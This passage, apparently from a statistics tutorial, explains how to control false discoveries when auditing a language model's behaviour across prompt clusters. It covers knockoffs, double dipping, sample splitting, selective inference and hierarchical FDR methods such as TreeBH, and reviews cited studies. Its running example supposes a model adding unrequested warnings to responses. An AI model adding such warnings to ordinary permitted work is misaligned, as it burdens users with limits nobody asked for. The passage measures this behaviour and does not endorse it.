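A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the cluster method fails only when researchers use a low threshold for counting a voxel as active, and that this was already well known. In an erratum on the NISOx blog, *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund and his co-authors narrowed their claim about the consequences to weakly significant results. The two sides disagreed about how much of the literature the problem affects, but both agree that the calculation fails in some common settings. Measuring how it performs required real null data.

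### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. They apply when many correlated features might predict one outcome, such as whether a response contains a warning. For each feature, the analyst generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, that relates to all the other features as the original does but has no link of its own to the outcome. Swapping any set of originals with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all originals and knockoffs unchanged. If an original predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff, the original is probably not needed to predict it.

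Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to a small language model, Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder had learned 32,768 features from one of the model's layers. Enkhbayar recorded their activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and kept the 512 most active features. A logistic regression then predicted the label from these 512 features and their 512 knockoffs. The score of feature j is

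Wⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the knockoff|

The score of a null feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative scores shows how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features (25.2%) passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

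Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold merely for lack of data. The published scores suggest that more than 25% carry information. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If null features are as often negative as positive, at most about 360 can be null, which leaves at least about 150 (30%) with real signal. Also, the null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about sentiment beyond that in the other 511, so a feature that duplicates another may be null even if it tracks sentiment well.

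The guarantee depends on the knockoffs, and their assumptions look doubtful here. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with an estimated covariance matrix. Sparse autoencoder features are zero for most inputs (one of the ten best was active on only 5% of them), while a normal variable is almost never exactly zero, so the knockoffs can't have the same distribution as the originals. They match the means and, roughly, the covariances. That may be good enough for a regression like this one, but Enkhbayar doesn't test it. The experiment also used a single random seed, and a new set of knockoffs might lead to a different selection of features. Running the same pipeline on shuffled labels would have been an easy check.

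Some of the supporting evidence is circular. The selected features' scores are 5.4 times as large as those of the rejected features, but the procedure selected them for their large scores. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train it. The paper also describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although under the method's assumptions null features produce such scores by chance.

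Even a perfect selection would show only which features accompany positive or negative reviews. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that a feature's observed activity generally does not determine the effect of changing it. In one of their examples, the model Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature for the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

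Knockoffs could help with a question that comes after the screen, but they don't replace BH in a screen of fixed clusters, where each cluster has its own test. For example, a model might add warnings to prompts about garden chemicals, and these prompts might also tend to be short, informal and phrased as safety questions. Knockoffs could show which of these properties still predicts warnings once the others are known. The auditor would need a realistic model of how the properties occur together, which is easier to build for a dozen properties of prompts than for 512 features of a neural network.

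## What if the same data form the clusters and test them?

The corrections described so far take the clusters as given. If the auditor builds the clusters from the same responses used to test them, the p-values can be far too small even when all responses are independent. As with correlated prompts, neither Bonferroni's correction nor BH can fix this. Statisticians call the mistake circular analysis or double dipping.

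### Clusters built from the outcome

If we sort 40 responses whose lengths come from a single normal distribution into a shorter half and a longer half, the two halves differ in mean length by about 1.6 standard deviations. A t-test then typically gives a p-value far below one in a million. This happens with practically every sample because the sorting creates the difference.

The same thing can happen in the running example if the auditor clusters the 200,000 responses instead of the prompts. Suppose the model adds an unrequested warning to 10% of its responses on every topic. Responses with warnings share some wording, so the embedding may place them near each other. In the extreme case, the 20,000 responses with warnings fill 500 clusters of 40, and the other 4,500 clusters contain none. Each of the 500 has a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁰, but the auditor has learned only that responses with warnings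 resemble one another.

A much weaker link also raises the number of false discoveries. Suppose the algorithm splits each topic into two clusters of 40, with expected warning rates of 15% and 5%. If the counts are roughly binomial, the screen flags about 610 clusters at the 0.05 cutoff instead of 210. At a cutoff of 12 warnings, it flags about 30 instead of two.

Biologists often cluster cells into presumed types and then test which genes differ between the types. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) tried this on 600 blood cells of a single known type. The algorithm divided them into groups of 64, 428 and 108 cells, and the usual test for a difference in gene activity gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups.

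### Clusters built from prompts

The screen in the running example avoids this problem because it clusters the prompts before the model answers them. The cluster boundaries can't depend on the responses, so if the responses are independent, the number of warnings in a null cluster at the base rate still follows the binomial distribution. Poor clustering may produce clusters that nobody can interpret, but it doesn't make their p-values too small.

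This protection fails if the prompts contain traces of the responses. Users who have just received a warning may write "stop lecturing me". If the auditor clusters these follow-up messages and counts the warnings in the preceding answers, the cluster of complaints will have a high count. The protection also fails if the auditor collected the prompts from conversations that users had reported.

An auditor comparing two models can safely cluster and test the same responses if the clustering algorithm doesn't receive the model labels. The auditor pools the responses, clusters them, and tests whether one model wrote more of the responses in a cluster. If the models behave alike, each response in a cluster is equally likely to come from either one, wherever the cluster boundaries fall. The auditor can therefore keep the clusters fixed and swap the two models' labels within each prompt, as in a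 paired comparison. The analysis becomes circular if the auditor tries several clusterings and keeps the one that best separates the models.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Even with clusters of prompts, an auditor can reuse the data through smaller decisions. If nothing stands out among 5,000 clusters, they may try 2,000 or 10,000, or switch to another embedding. After reading the top clusters, they may tell the judge to count "consult a professional" as a warning too, which raises the counts mainly in the clusters that led to the change. Or they may switch from warnings to refusals, apologies and flattery.

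Suppose an auditor screens for ten unrelated behaviors, and every cluster is null for all ten. With BH at 0.05, each screen has at most a 5% chance of flagging anything, but the chance that at least one screen flags something can reach 40%. If the auditor reports only a screen that flagged something, readers will put far too much trust in its list of clusters.

Correcting for the whole search raises the threshold only slightly. Ten behaviors and 5,000 clusters make 50,000 tests, for which Bonferroni's correction requires 16 warnings out of 40 instead of 15. Revisions to the judge's instructions are harder to account for, because nobody knows which revisions the auditor would have made if the data had come out differently. The auditor should base such decisions on data that the final test doesn't use.

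### The cost of splitting

In sample splitting, the auditor reserves part of the data for the final test. The auditor uses the rest to choose the behavior, write the judge's instructions and pick promising clusters, then fixes these choices before looking at the reserved data.

Splitting reduces power. In the running example with 100 real clusters at a rate of 30%, suppose the auditor puts 20 of each cluster's 40 prompts in each half. With BH at 0.05 and independent clusters, the average results are:

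| Design | Warnings needed | Real clusters flagged | Null clusters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 12 of 40 | 56 | 1.9 |
| Test all 5,000 clusters on the second half | 9 of 20 | 11 | 0.3 |
| Pick clusters on the first half, test those on the second | 6 of 20 in each half | 34 | 0.6 |

In the last design, about 58 real clusters and 55 null ones have at least six warnings in the first half. BH then corrects for about 113 tests instead of 5,000, which recovers much, but not all, of the lost power. An auditor who has fixed every choice in advance and clusters only prompts should therefore not split the data.

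If the auditor splits the data, all responses to a prompt must go in the same half. Suppose one prompt in ten always triggers a warning and the others never do, and a cluster contains four prompts with ten responses each. If the auditor puts five responses to each prompt in each half, a single such prompt produces five warnings out of 20 in the first half (p ≈ 0.043) and exactly five more in the second, so the second half will confirm every false flag. If the auditor instead puts two whole prompts in each half, a null cluster that looks suspicious in the first half looks suspicious again only 19% of the time, as often as any other null cluster. That is still too often for a test at 0.05, so the auditor also has to average the responses to each prompt. Prompts that share a template or a conversation should also stay together.

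Splitting the data doesn't help if the auditor assigns the held-out responses to clusters by the feature under test. If that feature is length, for example, long held-out responses will join the cluster of long responses even though they didn't help define it. Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 100 points from a single normal distribution. They clustered one part of the data, assigned each point in the other part to the cluster of its nearest neighbors, and tested only the second part. Over 2,000 simulated data sets, the p-values were far too small. An auditor can safely assign held-out responses by their prompts instead.

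### Selective inference for clusters

Selective inference tests the clusters on the data that produced them but corrects the p-value for the clustering. Gao and colleagues' version asks how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur among data sets that lead to the same clusters. For two clusters whose means lie a distance d apart, the p-value is

p = P(φ ≥ d | φ ∈ S)

where φ is the distance in a hypothetical data set in which the true means are equal, and S is the set of distances at which the algorithm would still find the same two clusters. To find S, the method pushes the two clusters together or pulls them apart, leaves everything else in the data unchanged, and works out whether the clustering would stay the same.

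Suppose the auditor measures two independent features of each response, both with a standard deviation of 1, and compares two clusters of 20 responses whose centers are 1.6 apart. If the auditor had fixed the clusters in advance, the p-value would be

P(φ ≥ 1.6) = exp(−1.6² / 0.2) ≈ 0.000003

where 0.2 is twice the sum 1/20 + 1/20. Now suppose the algorithm would have found these clusters only at distances of 1.5 or more. The p-value then becomes

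exp(−1.6² / 0.2) / exp(−1.5² / 0.2) ≈ 0.21

A distance of 1.6 is unremarkable among data sets in which the distance had to be at least 1.5.

On the 600 blood cells of one type, this method gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three types, the algorithm recovered the types almost exactly, and all three p-values were below 10⁻²⁷. The method can also miss differences that are easy to see in a plot. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length and tested five pairs of clusters that contained different species. Three of the five p-values were above 0.05. In those three cases, the observed distance between the clusters was close to the smallest distance at which the algorithm would still have found them.

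The method assumes independent, normally distributed observations with known variance. Overestimating the variance also works in large samples, but the variance is hard to estimate well from data that may contain real clusters. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends the approach to one feature at a time, still for normal data. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) addresses unknown variance, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) covers more than one pair.

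These assumptions fit a behavior screen badly. Whether a response contains a warning is a yes-or-no outcome, similar prompts aren't independent, and the method compares two clusters with each other, not one cluster with a base rate. For hierarchical clustering, the computing time also grows slightly faster than the square of the number of observations, which is probably too slow for 200,000 responses. Clustering the prompts, and splitting them where necessary, is simpler and assumes less.

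### Clusters of prompts with held-out validation

Pope and colleagues built a pipeline along these lines to describe how a change to a language model affects its behavior. They used three collections of prompts:

- Persona contains statements in 135 categories such as "agreeableness", with 1,000 statements each. The categories serve as clusters.
- BOLD contains 23,679 beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia, which an algorithm grouped into 50 clusters.
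- TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, grouped into 15 clusters.

Both models answer the same prompts. Within each cluster, the pipeline divides the prompts into a construction set and a validation set, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same set. A language model reads 20 of each model's responses from the construction set and describes how the two models differ. A second language model, the discriminator, receives this description and one response from the validation set, without being told which model wrote it. The discriminator rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model.

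Pope and colleagues rank all the ratings for a description and use a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether the original model's responses rank higher than the changed model's. They then apply BH at 0.05 to the descriptions from each collection. They also report the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random one from the changed model. An AUC of 0.5 means the description doesn't help tell the models apart.

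The first experiment tested whether the pipeline could find a known change. The changed model was a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instructed to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. For each of 36 traits, the pipeline described the difference on prompts about the other 35. Pope and colleagues repeated this four times. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed validation.

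A judge then decided whether each description named the trait. At least one did in every run, but that is an easy test to pass. With 35 chances per run, a judge that wrongly said yes 5% of the time would find at least one match in 83% of runs. The share of clusters that produced a matching description is more informative. It averaged 65%, ranging from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for wanting to influence the world. On a sample of 60 descriptions, the judge agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

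About a third of the descriptions passed validation without naming the trait that caused the difference. They still separated the models well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. A description can pass because it mentions a consequence of the trait.

The second experiment covered the two changes already mentioned, training on reasoning (here a Llama model learned from DeepSeek-R1) and unlearning the Harry Potter books, as well as knowledge editing, which overwrote ten facts in another Llama model. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed over three runs (the paper's text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts for reasoning distillation):

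| Change | Ratings per description | Persona (135) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The unlearned model had the most ratings per description, so its low counts are not due to a smaller sample. The ten or so descriptions that passed on BOLD had an average AUC of only 0.59. Most were about vague or incomplete answers to factual prompts, a plausible side effect of training a model to forget names and events.

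The number of discoveries also depends on the discriminator. When Pope and colleagues compared discriminators across three collections, ten descriptions of the unlearned model passed with Qwen3-Next, the one they chose, while one passed with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two with GPT-5 nano. Qwen3-Next may be better at telling the models apart, since all three discriminators were given the same kind of held-out responses. But an auditor who chose among them after seeing these counts could report either few side effects or many.

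### Pairing and the unlearning result

The Mann–Whitney test treats the two models' ratings as unrelated samples, even though both models answer the same prompts. If the discriminator rates both models' answers to the same prompt, ignoring this pairing probably makes the p-values too large, and a permutation test that randomly swaps the two ratings within each prompt might detect smaller differences.

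TruthfulQA raises a different problem. It has only about 54 questions per cluster, so Pope and colleagues sampled each question 20 to 100 times. The 400 ratings for an unlearning description therefore come from at most a few dozen questions. These ratings can show that the models differ on those questions, but the p-value overstates the evidence that the models differ on new questions about the same topic.

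Pope and colleagues take the zero on Persona as a sign that the pipeline "does not hallucinate differences" when the effects are small or the prompts don't bring them out. The result is reassuring, but unlearning is not a true null case. The results on BOLD suggest that the model changed, and nobody knows whether its answers to Persona prompts changed too.

Three runs are also too few to show how often the pipeline would report something false. Even if it did so in half of all runs, three in a row would produce empty lists one time in eight. The 405 individual tests are better evidence. None had a p-value below 0.05/135, or about 0.0004. If the true error rate at that cutoff were 1%, there would be no p-values below it less than 2% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. So the p-values are probably not wrong by a large factor on Persona prompts. Measuring the error rate properly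 would take many control runs that compare a model with itself.

### A real cluster with a wrong description

Held-out data can also show that a cluster is real but its description is wrong. Johnson and colleagues had students describe groups of images that an object detector had mostly missed. They collected 180 descriptions and found enough matching images to check 136 of them. For 51% of these, the detector performed at least 20 percentage points worse on the matching images. The share was 73% for groups from one search algorithm, 49% for groups from another, and 35% for random samples of errors. Only the difference between the first algorithm and the random samples was statistically significant. The matching images came from the same collection that the algorithms had searched, so any overlap with the original groups would have made the descriptions look more accurate than they were.

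Both algorithms use the detector's errors to form the groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms therefore pick out the errors within a broader category on which the detector does no worse than usual. Such a group has a high error rate and a clear theme, but the theme doesn't explain the errors.

In the running example, suppose 400 prompts concern garden chemicals and the model adds warnings to 40 of its responses, which matches the base rate of 10%. A clustering algorithm that uses the warning labels might form a cluster of 40 prompts, 30 of which (75%) received responses with warnings. "Questions about garden chemicals" describes every prompt in this cluster, but it also describes the other 360, where only ten responses contain warnings.

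People also disagreed about what the groups had in common. Three students described each group. Of the 40 groups that the algorithms found, the three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% and three different ones for 30%. So a correct description may be only one of several that fit the same examples, and an auditor who asks a language model for a single description won't see the others.

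*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by separating the search for a hypothesis from its validation. Its tool, SemSlicer, takes a description such as "related to Muslims" and has a language model label every text in a data set as matching or not. The user can then measure performance on all matching texts instead of the examples that suggested the description. In a test on 26 groups with known members, seven had significantly lower accuracy than the data set as a whole. SemSlicer's labels identified all seven and one other group, even though many labels were wrong.

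For the garden cluster, the auditor would label all 200,000 prompts and compute the warning rate over all 400 that match. Leaving out the original cluster would be a mistake here because the algorithm has already put most of the warnings in it. The 2.8% rate among the remaining 360 prompts is therefore as misleading as the cluster's 75%.

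## Can related clusters be tested as groups first?

An auditor would rarely report 5,000 narrow clusters one at a time. Questions about weedkillers, pesticides and slug pellets may form three clusters, but a developer will want a single finding about garden chemicals. Suppose the 5,000 clusters of the running example fall into 100 topics of 50 clusters each, and the 100 real clusters lie in just five topics, 20 in each. BH on all 5,000 clusters flags about 56 real clusters and two null ones. The null clusters usually fall outside the five real topics, each in a different topic, so if the auditor lists every topic that contains a flagged cluster, about a quarter of the listed topics are false on average.

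A hierarchical correction tests the topics first, then tests clusters only within the topics that pass. This gives the list of topics its own error guarantee. It may also reduce the evidence required for each cluster, since most clusters are never tested, but by less than one might expect.

### A hypothesis for every node

The auditor can arrange the clusters as a tree, with ten domains such as "home and garden" at the top, ten topics in each domain and 50 clusters in each topic. Under the logic described in *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017), the null hypothesis for a topic is that all its clusters are null, and the null hypothesis for a domain is that all its topics are null. If one cluster is real, its topic and domain are therefore real too. Statisticians call the children of one node a family, such as the 50 clusters in a topic.

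The simplest p-value for a topic comes from pooling. The auditor adds up the warnings in all 2,000 prompts and runs the binomial test on the total. Simes' method instead combines the p-values of the clusters. With k clusters and p-values ranked from p₍₁₎ to p₍ₖ₎, the topic's p-value is

p = min over j of (k/j) · p₍ⱼ₎

This number is at or below q exactly when applying BH at level q to the k clusters alone would flag at least one of them. It is a valid p-value if the clusters are independent or have positive regression dependence. Fisher's method, which the software by Bogomolov and colleagues also offers, sums the logarithms of the p-values and requires the clusters to be independent.

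The choice matters a lot, as two invented topics of five clusters show:

| Warnings in the five clusters (of 40 each) | Pooled p-value | Fisher | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 9, 5, 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 14, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.00009 |

Pooling detects a moderate effect that many clusters share, but it misses a single strong cluster when the rest of the group is ordinary. Simes' method detects the strong cluster easily but is less sensitive to the shared effect.

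Pooling also fails when effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose training raises the warning rate from 10% to 20% in 20 of a topic's 50 clusters and lowers it to zero in another 20. The topic's overall rate stays at 10%, so no test of the pooled count can detect the change, however many prompts the auditor collects. Simes' method uses the smallest p-values, and clusters whose rate has fallen don't offset them. In this example it would usually give the topic a p-value below 0.01. An auditor who also wants to detect decreases has to compute a two-sided p-value for each cluster before combining them.

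### Which flags count in the error rate

On a tree, the FDR depends on which flags go into the denominator. Suppose a screen flags the domain "home and garden" and three of its topics. In "garden chemicals", which is real, it flags four real clusters. In "power tools", which is null, it flags one null cluster. "Ladders and roofing" is real, but no single cluster in it stands out enough to be flagged. That makes nine flags, two of them false, and the false discovery proportion can take several values:

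| Flags counted | False | Total | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node (full tree) | 2 | 9 | 22% |
| Topics only (level-restricted) | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Clusters only (level-restricted) | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Flags with no flagged node below them (outer nodes) | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| Clusters, averaged over the three topics | | | (0 + 100% + 0)/3 = 33% |

Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology*, aimed to control the FDR of this kind of hierarchical procedure, and Bogomolov and colleagues credit him with distinguishing the full-tree, level-restricted and outer-node versions. The full-tree FDR covers everything in the report, but it can look misleadingly low because every real cluster also adds a real topic and a real domain, and these extra true flags reduce the proportion that are false. The level-restricted FDR is the expected proportion of false findings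 at a single level, such as among the listed topics or among the listed clusters. The outer-node FDR suits someone who reads only the most specific finding on each branch.

An auditor can't get the outer-node guarantee by running BH on all nodes and then deleting the broader findings, because deleting true flags can raise the proportion of false ones among those left. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) names Yekutieli's method as the only earlier one its authors knew of that controls the outer-node FDR on a tree. Familywise control still holds after any such deletion, because removing flags can't add a false one to a list that had none.

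The average over topics is the most useful measure when a different specialist takes over each topic. Controlling it limits the share of false clusters that a specialist receives, averaged over specialists. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, show how far this average can be from the FDR of the combined list. If 36 of 40 selected topics have one correct flag each, and the other four have ten flags each, half of them false, the average proportion is 5%, but 20 of all 76 flags (26%) are false. The average can also be the higher of the two. If 20 topics have one correct and one false flag each, and another 20 have 18 correct flags each, the average is 25%, but only 5% of the combined list is false.

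### Yekutieli's top-down procedure

Yekutieli's procedure applies BH one family at a time:

1. Run BH at level q on the nodes at the top of the tree.
2. For every node flagged, run BH at the same level q on its children.
3. Repeat for the children flagged in step 2, and stop on each branch when there is nothing left to test or nothing passes.

Running BH at level q in many families doesn't keep the overall FDR at q. For independent test statistics, Yekutieli gives the approximation

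FDR ≈ q · (families tested + discoveries) / (discoveries + 1)

and an upper bound of 2 × 1.44 × q, or 2.88q. An auditor who wants a guaranteed 5% therefore runs BH at 0.05/2.88, which is about 0.0174.

Suppose the example with five real topics uses a two-level tree of topics and clusters. A real topic averages 360 warnings in 2,000 prompts, while a null topic averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 13, so pooling identifies the five real topics almost every time. Within each of them, BH at 0.0174 flags clusters with ten or more warnings. The procedure finds about 80 of the 100 real clusters and fewer than one null cluster. Flat BH, which tests all 5,000 clusters at once, finds 56 real clusters. The bound of 2.88 is also very cautious here, because with six families tested and about 86 discoveries, the approximation puts the FDR at only 1.06q.

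This looks like a large gain, but it depends on the test of a topic being independent of the tests of its clusters. If they are independent, a null topic that passes by luck is no more likely than any other null topic to contain clusters with small p-values. When the same 2,000 prompts are used for both, the chance variation that lets a null topic pass also tends to lower the p-values of its clusters.

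### Adjusting for the selection of topics

Benjamini and Bogomolov demonstrate the problem with families in which every hypothesis is null. They select a family if its smallest p-value is below 0.05, then test its members with Bonferroni's correction at 0.05. Without selection, 5% of families would contain a false flag. With 20 hypotheses per family, the rule selects 64% of the families, and on average 7.6% of those selected contain a false flag. With two hypotheses per family, it selects only 10%, and on average just over half of those selected contain a false flag. Stricter selection therefore increases the share of selected families that contain a false flag.

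They also explain why no method can promise a low error rate in each selected family for every possible selection rule. Suppose the auditor selects exactly those topics in which BH flags a cluster. If a null topic is among them, everything flagged in it is false. The most the auditor can hope for is a low average over the selected topics. Benjamini and Bogomolov achieve this as follows:

1. Select topics by a rule fixed in advance, for example BH on the topics' p-values. Let R be the number selected out of m.
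2. In each selected topic, run BH at level R·q/m instead of q.

If the p-values in different topics are independent, the false discovery proportion, averaged over the selected topics and then over repetitions of the screen, is at most q. As in the proof for BH, two factors cancel: each of the R selected topics has a weight of 1/R in the average and an FDR of at most R·q/m, so it contributes at most q/m. (The selection rule must meet a technical condition: changing the p-values in a selected topic must not change how many topics are selected as long as that topic stays among them. BH meets it.)

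With five of 100 topics selected, the level within each topic falls to 0.05 × 5/100 = 0.0025. A cluster then needs 12 warnings out of 40, the same as under flat BH. Without the adjustment, BH at 0.05 within the five topics would require only nine warnings and find about 89 of the 100 real clusters.

With the lower bar, the auditor loses any assurance about a topic that got onto the list by luck. Suppose the auditor runs BH at 0.05 inside every topic and lists every topic with at least one flagged cluster. The five real topics make the list, but so do about two of the 95 null ones, usually because of a single cluster with 12 or more warnings. The false discovery proportion averaged over the listed topics is about 27%. The combined list of clusters still has a low proportion of false flags, around four among more than 90, because most of its clusters are real ones from the five real topics.

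### Concentrated and scattered effects

It is no coincidence that the adjusted procedure and flat BH both need 12 warnings. Let n be the number of clusters per topic. If BH flags r clusters in a selected topic, its adjusted cutoff there is

(r/n) · (R·q/m) = r·R·q / (m·n)

If flat BH makes F flags in total, its cutoff is F·q/(m·n). When each of the R selected topics has r flags, F is about r·R, so the two cutoffs are about the same. The adjustment therefore gives a looser cutoff than flat BH only in topics with more flags than the average selected topic, and a stricter one in topics with fewer.

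The tree can also do harm. Suppose the 100 real clusters are scattered, one in each topic. A topic then has 208 warnings on average instead of 200, an increase of 0.6 standard deviations. Even an uncorrected test at 0.05 would detect this only about 15% of the time, and BH on the 100 topics would usually select none of them. The average results for both arrangements are:

| Procedure | Warnings needed (concentrated) | Real clusters flagged (concentrated) | Null clusters flagged (concentrated) | Real clusters flagged (scattered) |
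|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat BH | 12 of 40 | 56 | 1.9 | 56 |
| Pooled topics, then BH at 0.05 | 9 of 40 | 89 | 2.3 | fewer than 1 |
| Pooled topics, then adjusted BH | 12 of 40 | 56 | 0.1 | fewer than 1 |
| Simes topics, then adjusted BH | 12 of 40 | 56 | 0.1 | 56 |
| Split prompts, then BH at 0.05 | 8 of 30 | 72 | 1.2 | fewer than 1 |

With Simes' method, the procedure behaves like flat BH when the real clusters are scattered across topics. A topic with one extreme cluster has a p-value 50 times that cluster's, and comparing this with R·q/100 is the same as comparing the cluster's own p-value with R·q/5,000. In the concentrated case, the procedure finds as many real clusters as flat BH and nearly eliminates the null ones, because a lone null cluster with 12 warnings no longer gets its topic selected. Simes' method is therefore the safer default for an auditor who doesn't know how a behavior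 is distributed.

The last row of the table shows a valid way to use a less strict threshold. The auditor sets aside ten prompts from each cluster to test the topics and uses the other 30 to test the clusters. If responses to different prompts are independent, BH at the full 0.05 then keeps the FDR at 5% in every selected topic, not just on average. Each topic test has 500 prompts, enough to identify the five real topics, and the auditor finds 72 real clusters instead of 56. But this works only if the real clusters are concentrated in a few topics, and an auditor who wrongly assumes they are finds almost nothing.

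### Parents and children that share prompts

Without such a split, a topic and its clusters are tested on the same data. The pooled count of a topic is the sum of its clusters' counts, so with 50 null clusters of equal size, each cluster's count has a correlation of 0.14 with the total. The link is much stronger with Simes' method, where one extreme cluster can get a topic selected by itself. If the auditor then runs BH inside the topic at the level the topic just passed, or a looser one, BH always flags at least one cluster, so a null topic that passes always adds a false cluster to the list.

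Bogomolov and colleagues' TreeBH procedure allows for this and extends the Benjamini–Bogomolov adjustment to trees of any depth. It first applies BH at level q to the domains. It then tests each later family at q multiplied by the share of nodes flagged in each family on the path to it, so branches with more findings get a looser cutoff. With q = 0.05, if BH flags two of the ten domains and then three of the ten topics in one of them, the clusters in those three topics are tested at 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003. If it flags two of ten topics in the other flagged domain, their clusters are tested at 0.002.

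TreeBH controls a weighted average of the false discovery proportions in the tested families at each level. The p-values of a cluster, its topic and its domain may depend on one another in any way, but the p-values within each family must be positively dependent on one another and on those of the siblings of the topic and domain above it. The guarantee also holds for Simes' method with the same q at every level if the clusters' p-values satisfy positive regression dependence as a whole. A stricter version works under any dependence, but for the clusters in this tree it divides the testing level by about 9.1, the factor that the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction uses for 5,000 tests.

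Bogomolov and colleagues tried TreeBH on data about gut bacteria and colorectal cancer, with 496 types of bacteria grouped by biological rank. At the 0.05 level, flat BH flagged 33 types from 24 species, while TreeBH flagged 19 types from 17 species. Four of TreeBH's species were ones flat BH had missed, including two from *Fusobacterium*'s wider group, which earlier research had linked to the disease. Of the 11 species that only flat BH flagged, ten were labeled "Unknown". Bogomolov and colleagues see this as a gain in interpretable findings, and it may be, but nobody knows which bacteria are truly related to the cancer. Bacteria with missing labels had also been grouped together, so TreeBH probably could not draw much on evidence from their real relatives. Clusters grouped under a "miscellaneous" topic in a behavior screen would probably have the same problem.

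*On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (Lynch and Guo, 2016) presents procedures that control the full-tree FDR under several kinds of dependence. They test the tree level by level and loosen the cutoffs as the total number of flags grows. One procedure needs only positive dependence, which can include the dependence between a parent and its children. For a single cluster among 5,000, its cutoff is r·q/5,000, where r is the number of flagged topics plus the number of flagged clusters. In the concentrated example, counting the topics adds only five to r, and a cluster still needs 12 warnings.

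Lynch and Guo's most powerful procedure assumes that p-values at different depths of the tree are independent. In simulations it kept the FDR below 5% even when all test statistics had a correlation of 0.75. However, each parent in these simulations had its own test statistic, not one calculated from its children. In their example with real data, on 3,261 groups of microbes, the abundance of each group is the total for the microbes in it, so the assumption fails. The procedure flagged 1,156 groups at the 0.05 level, but it is hard to say how many of them are real. Yekutieli's procedure, which also assumes independence, flagged 230, and the version that is valid under any dependence flagged 92.

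*STAR* (Lei, Ramdas and Fithian, 2017) addresses a weakness of all top-down methods, which stop early if the evidence near the top of the tree is weak. The method starts with the whole tree as the candidate list and removes the least promising leaves until the estimated false discovery proportion is low enough. While choosing what to remove, the analyst sees only masked p-values, so a displayed value of 0.03 could stand for either 0.03 or 0.97. Null p-values fall above 0.5 about as often as below, so the method can use the hidden information to estimate the false discovery proportion.

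STAR requires the null p-values to be independent of one another and of the non-null p-values. Lei and colleagues therefore warn that it doesn't apply when a parent's p-value is computed from those of its descendants, as with Simes' method. Pooling is ruled out for the same reason. A behavior screen also produces discrete p-values, because they are computed from counts. Eight warnings out of 40 give p ≈ 0.042, but no count gives 0.958, so the masked value would reveal which of the two was the actual p-value. The auditor would have to randomize the p-values first, as Lei and colleagues do with discrete data on incomes. *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses That Have a Branching Tree Dependence* (2019) presents another method that starts from the leaves, developed for data on the gut bacteria of patients with ulcerative colitis.

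### A familywise guarantee for topics

To publish a claim, the auditor can use Meinshausen's 2008 method, which controls the FWER on the whole tree. The method tests a node only if its parent has passed. Lynch and Guo describe the cutoff for a node as α times the share of all leaves that lie below it. In the example, this is 0.005 for a domain, 0.0005 for a topic and 0.00001 for a cluster.

Parents and children share prompts, but this doesn't weaken the method's control of false flags. To make a false flag, the method must first flag a null node with no null node above it. No two such nodes have a cluster in common, so their cutoffs add up to at most α, and by the union bound so does the chance of any false flag. A cluster still needs 15 warnings, as under Bonferroni's correction, so the method finds only about 19 of the 100 real clusters. But if the 100 clusters lie in five topics, it also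 flags all five topics practically every time. The auditor can then report that the model warns too often about garden chemicals, even if the evidence is too weak to name the individual clusters.

Lynch and Guo compare the methods on a small tree with one node at the top, two below it and four leaves. The top node has a p-value of 0.01, and its children have 0.75 and 0.008. The second child's leaves have 0.03 and 0.05. At the 0.05 level, both Meinshausen's and Yekutieli's methods flag the top node and its second child, then stop. Lynch and Guo's procedure for positive dependence also flags the two leaves, because its cutoff for a leaf reaches 0.05 when four nodes are flagged in total.

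### Fixing the tree in advance

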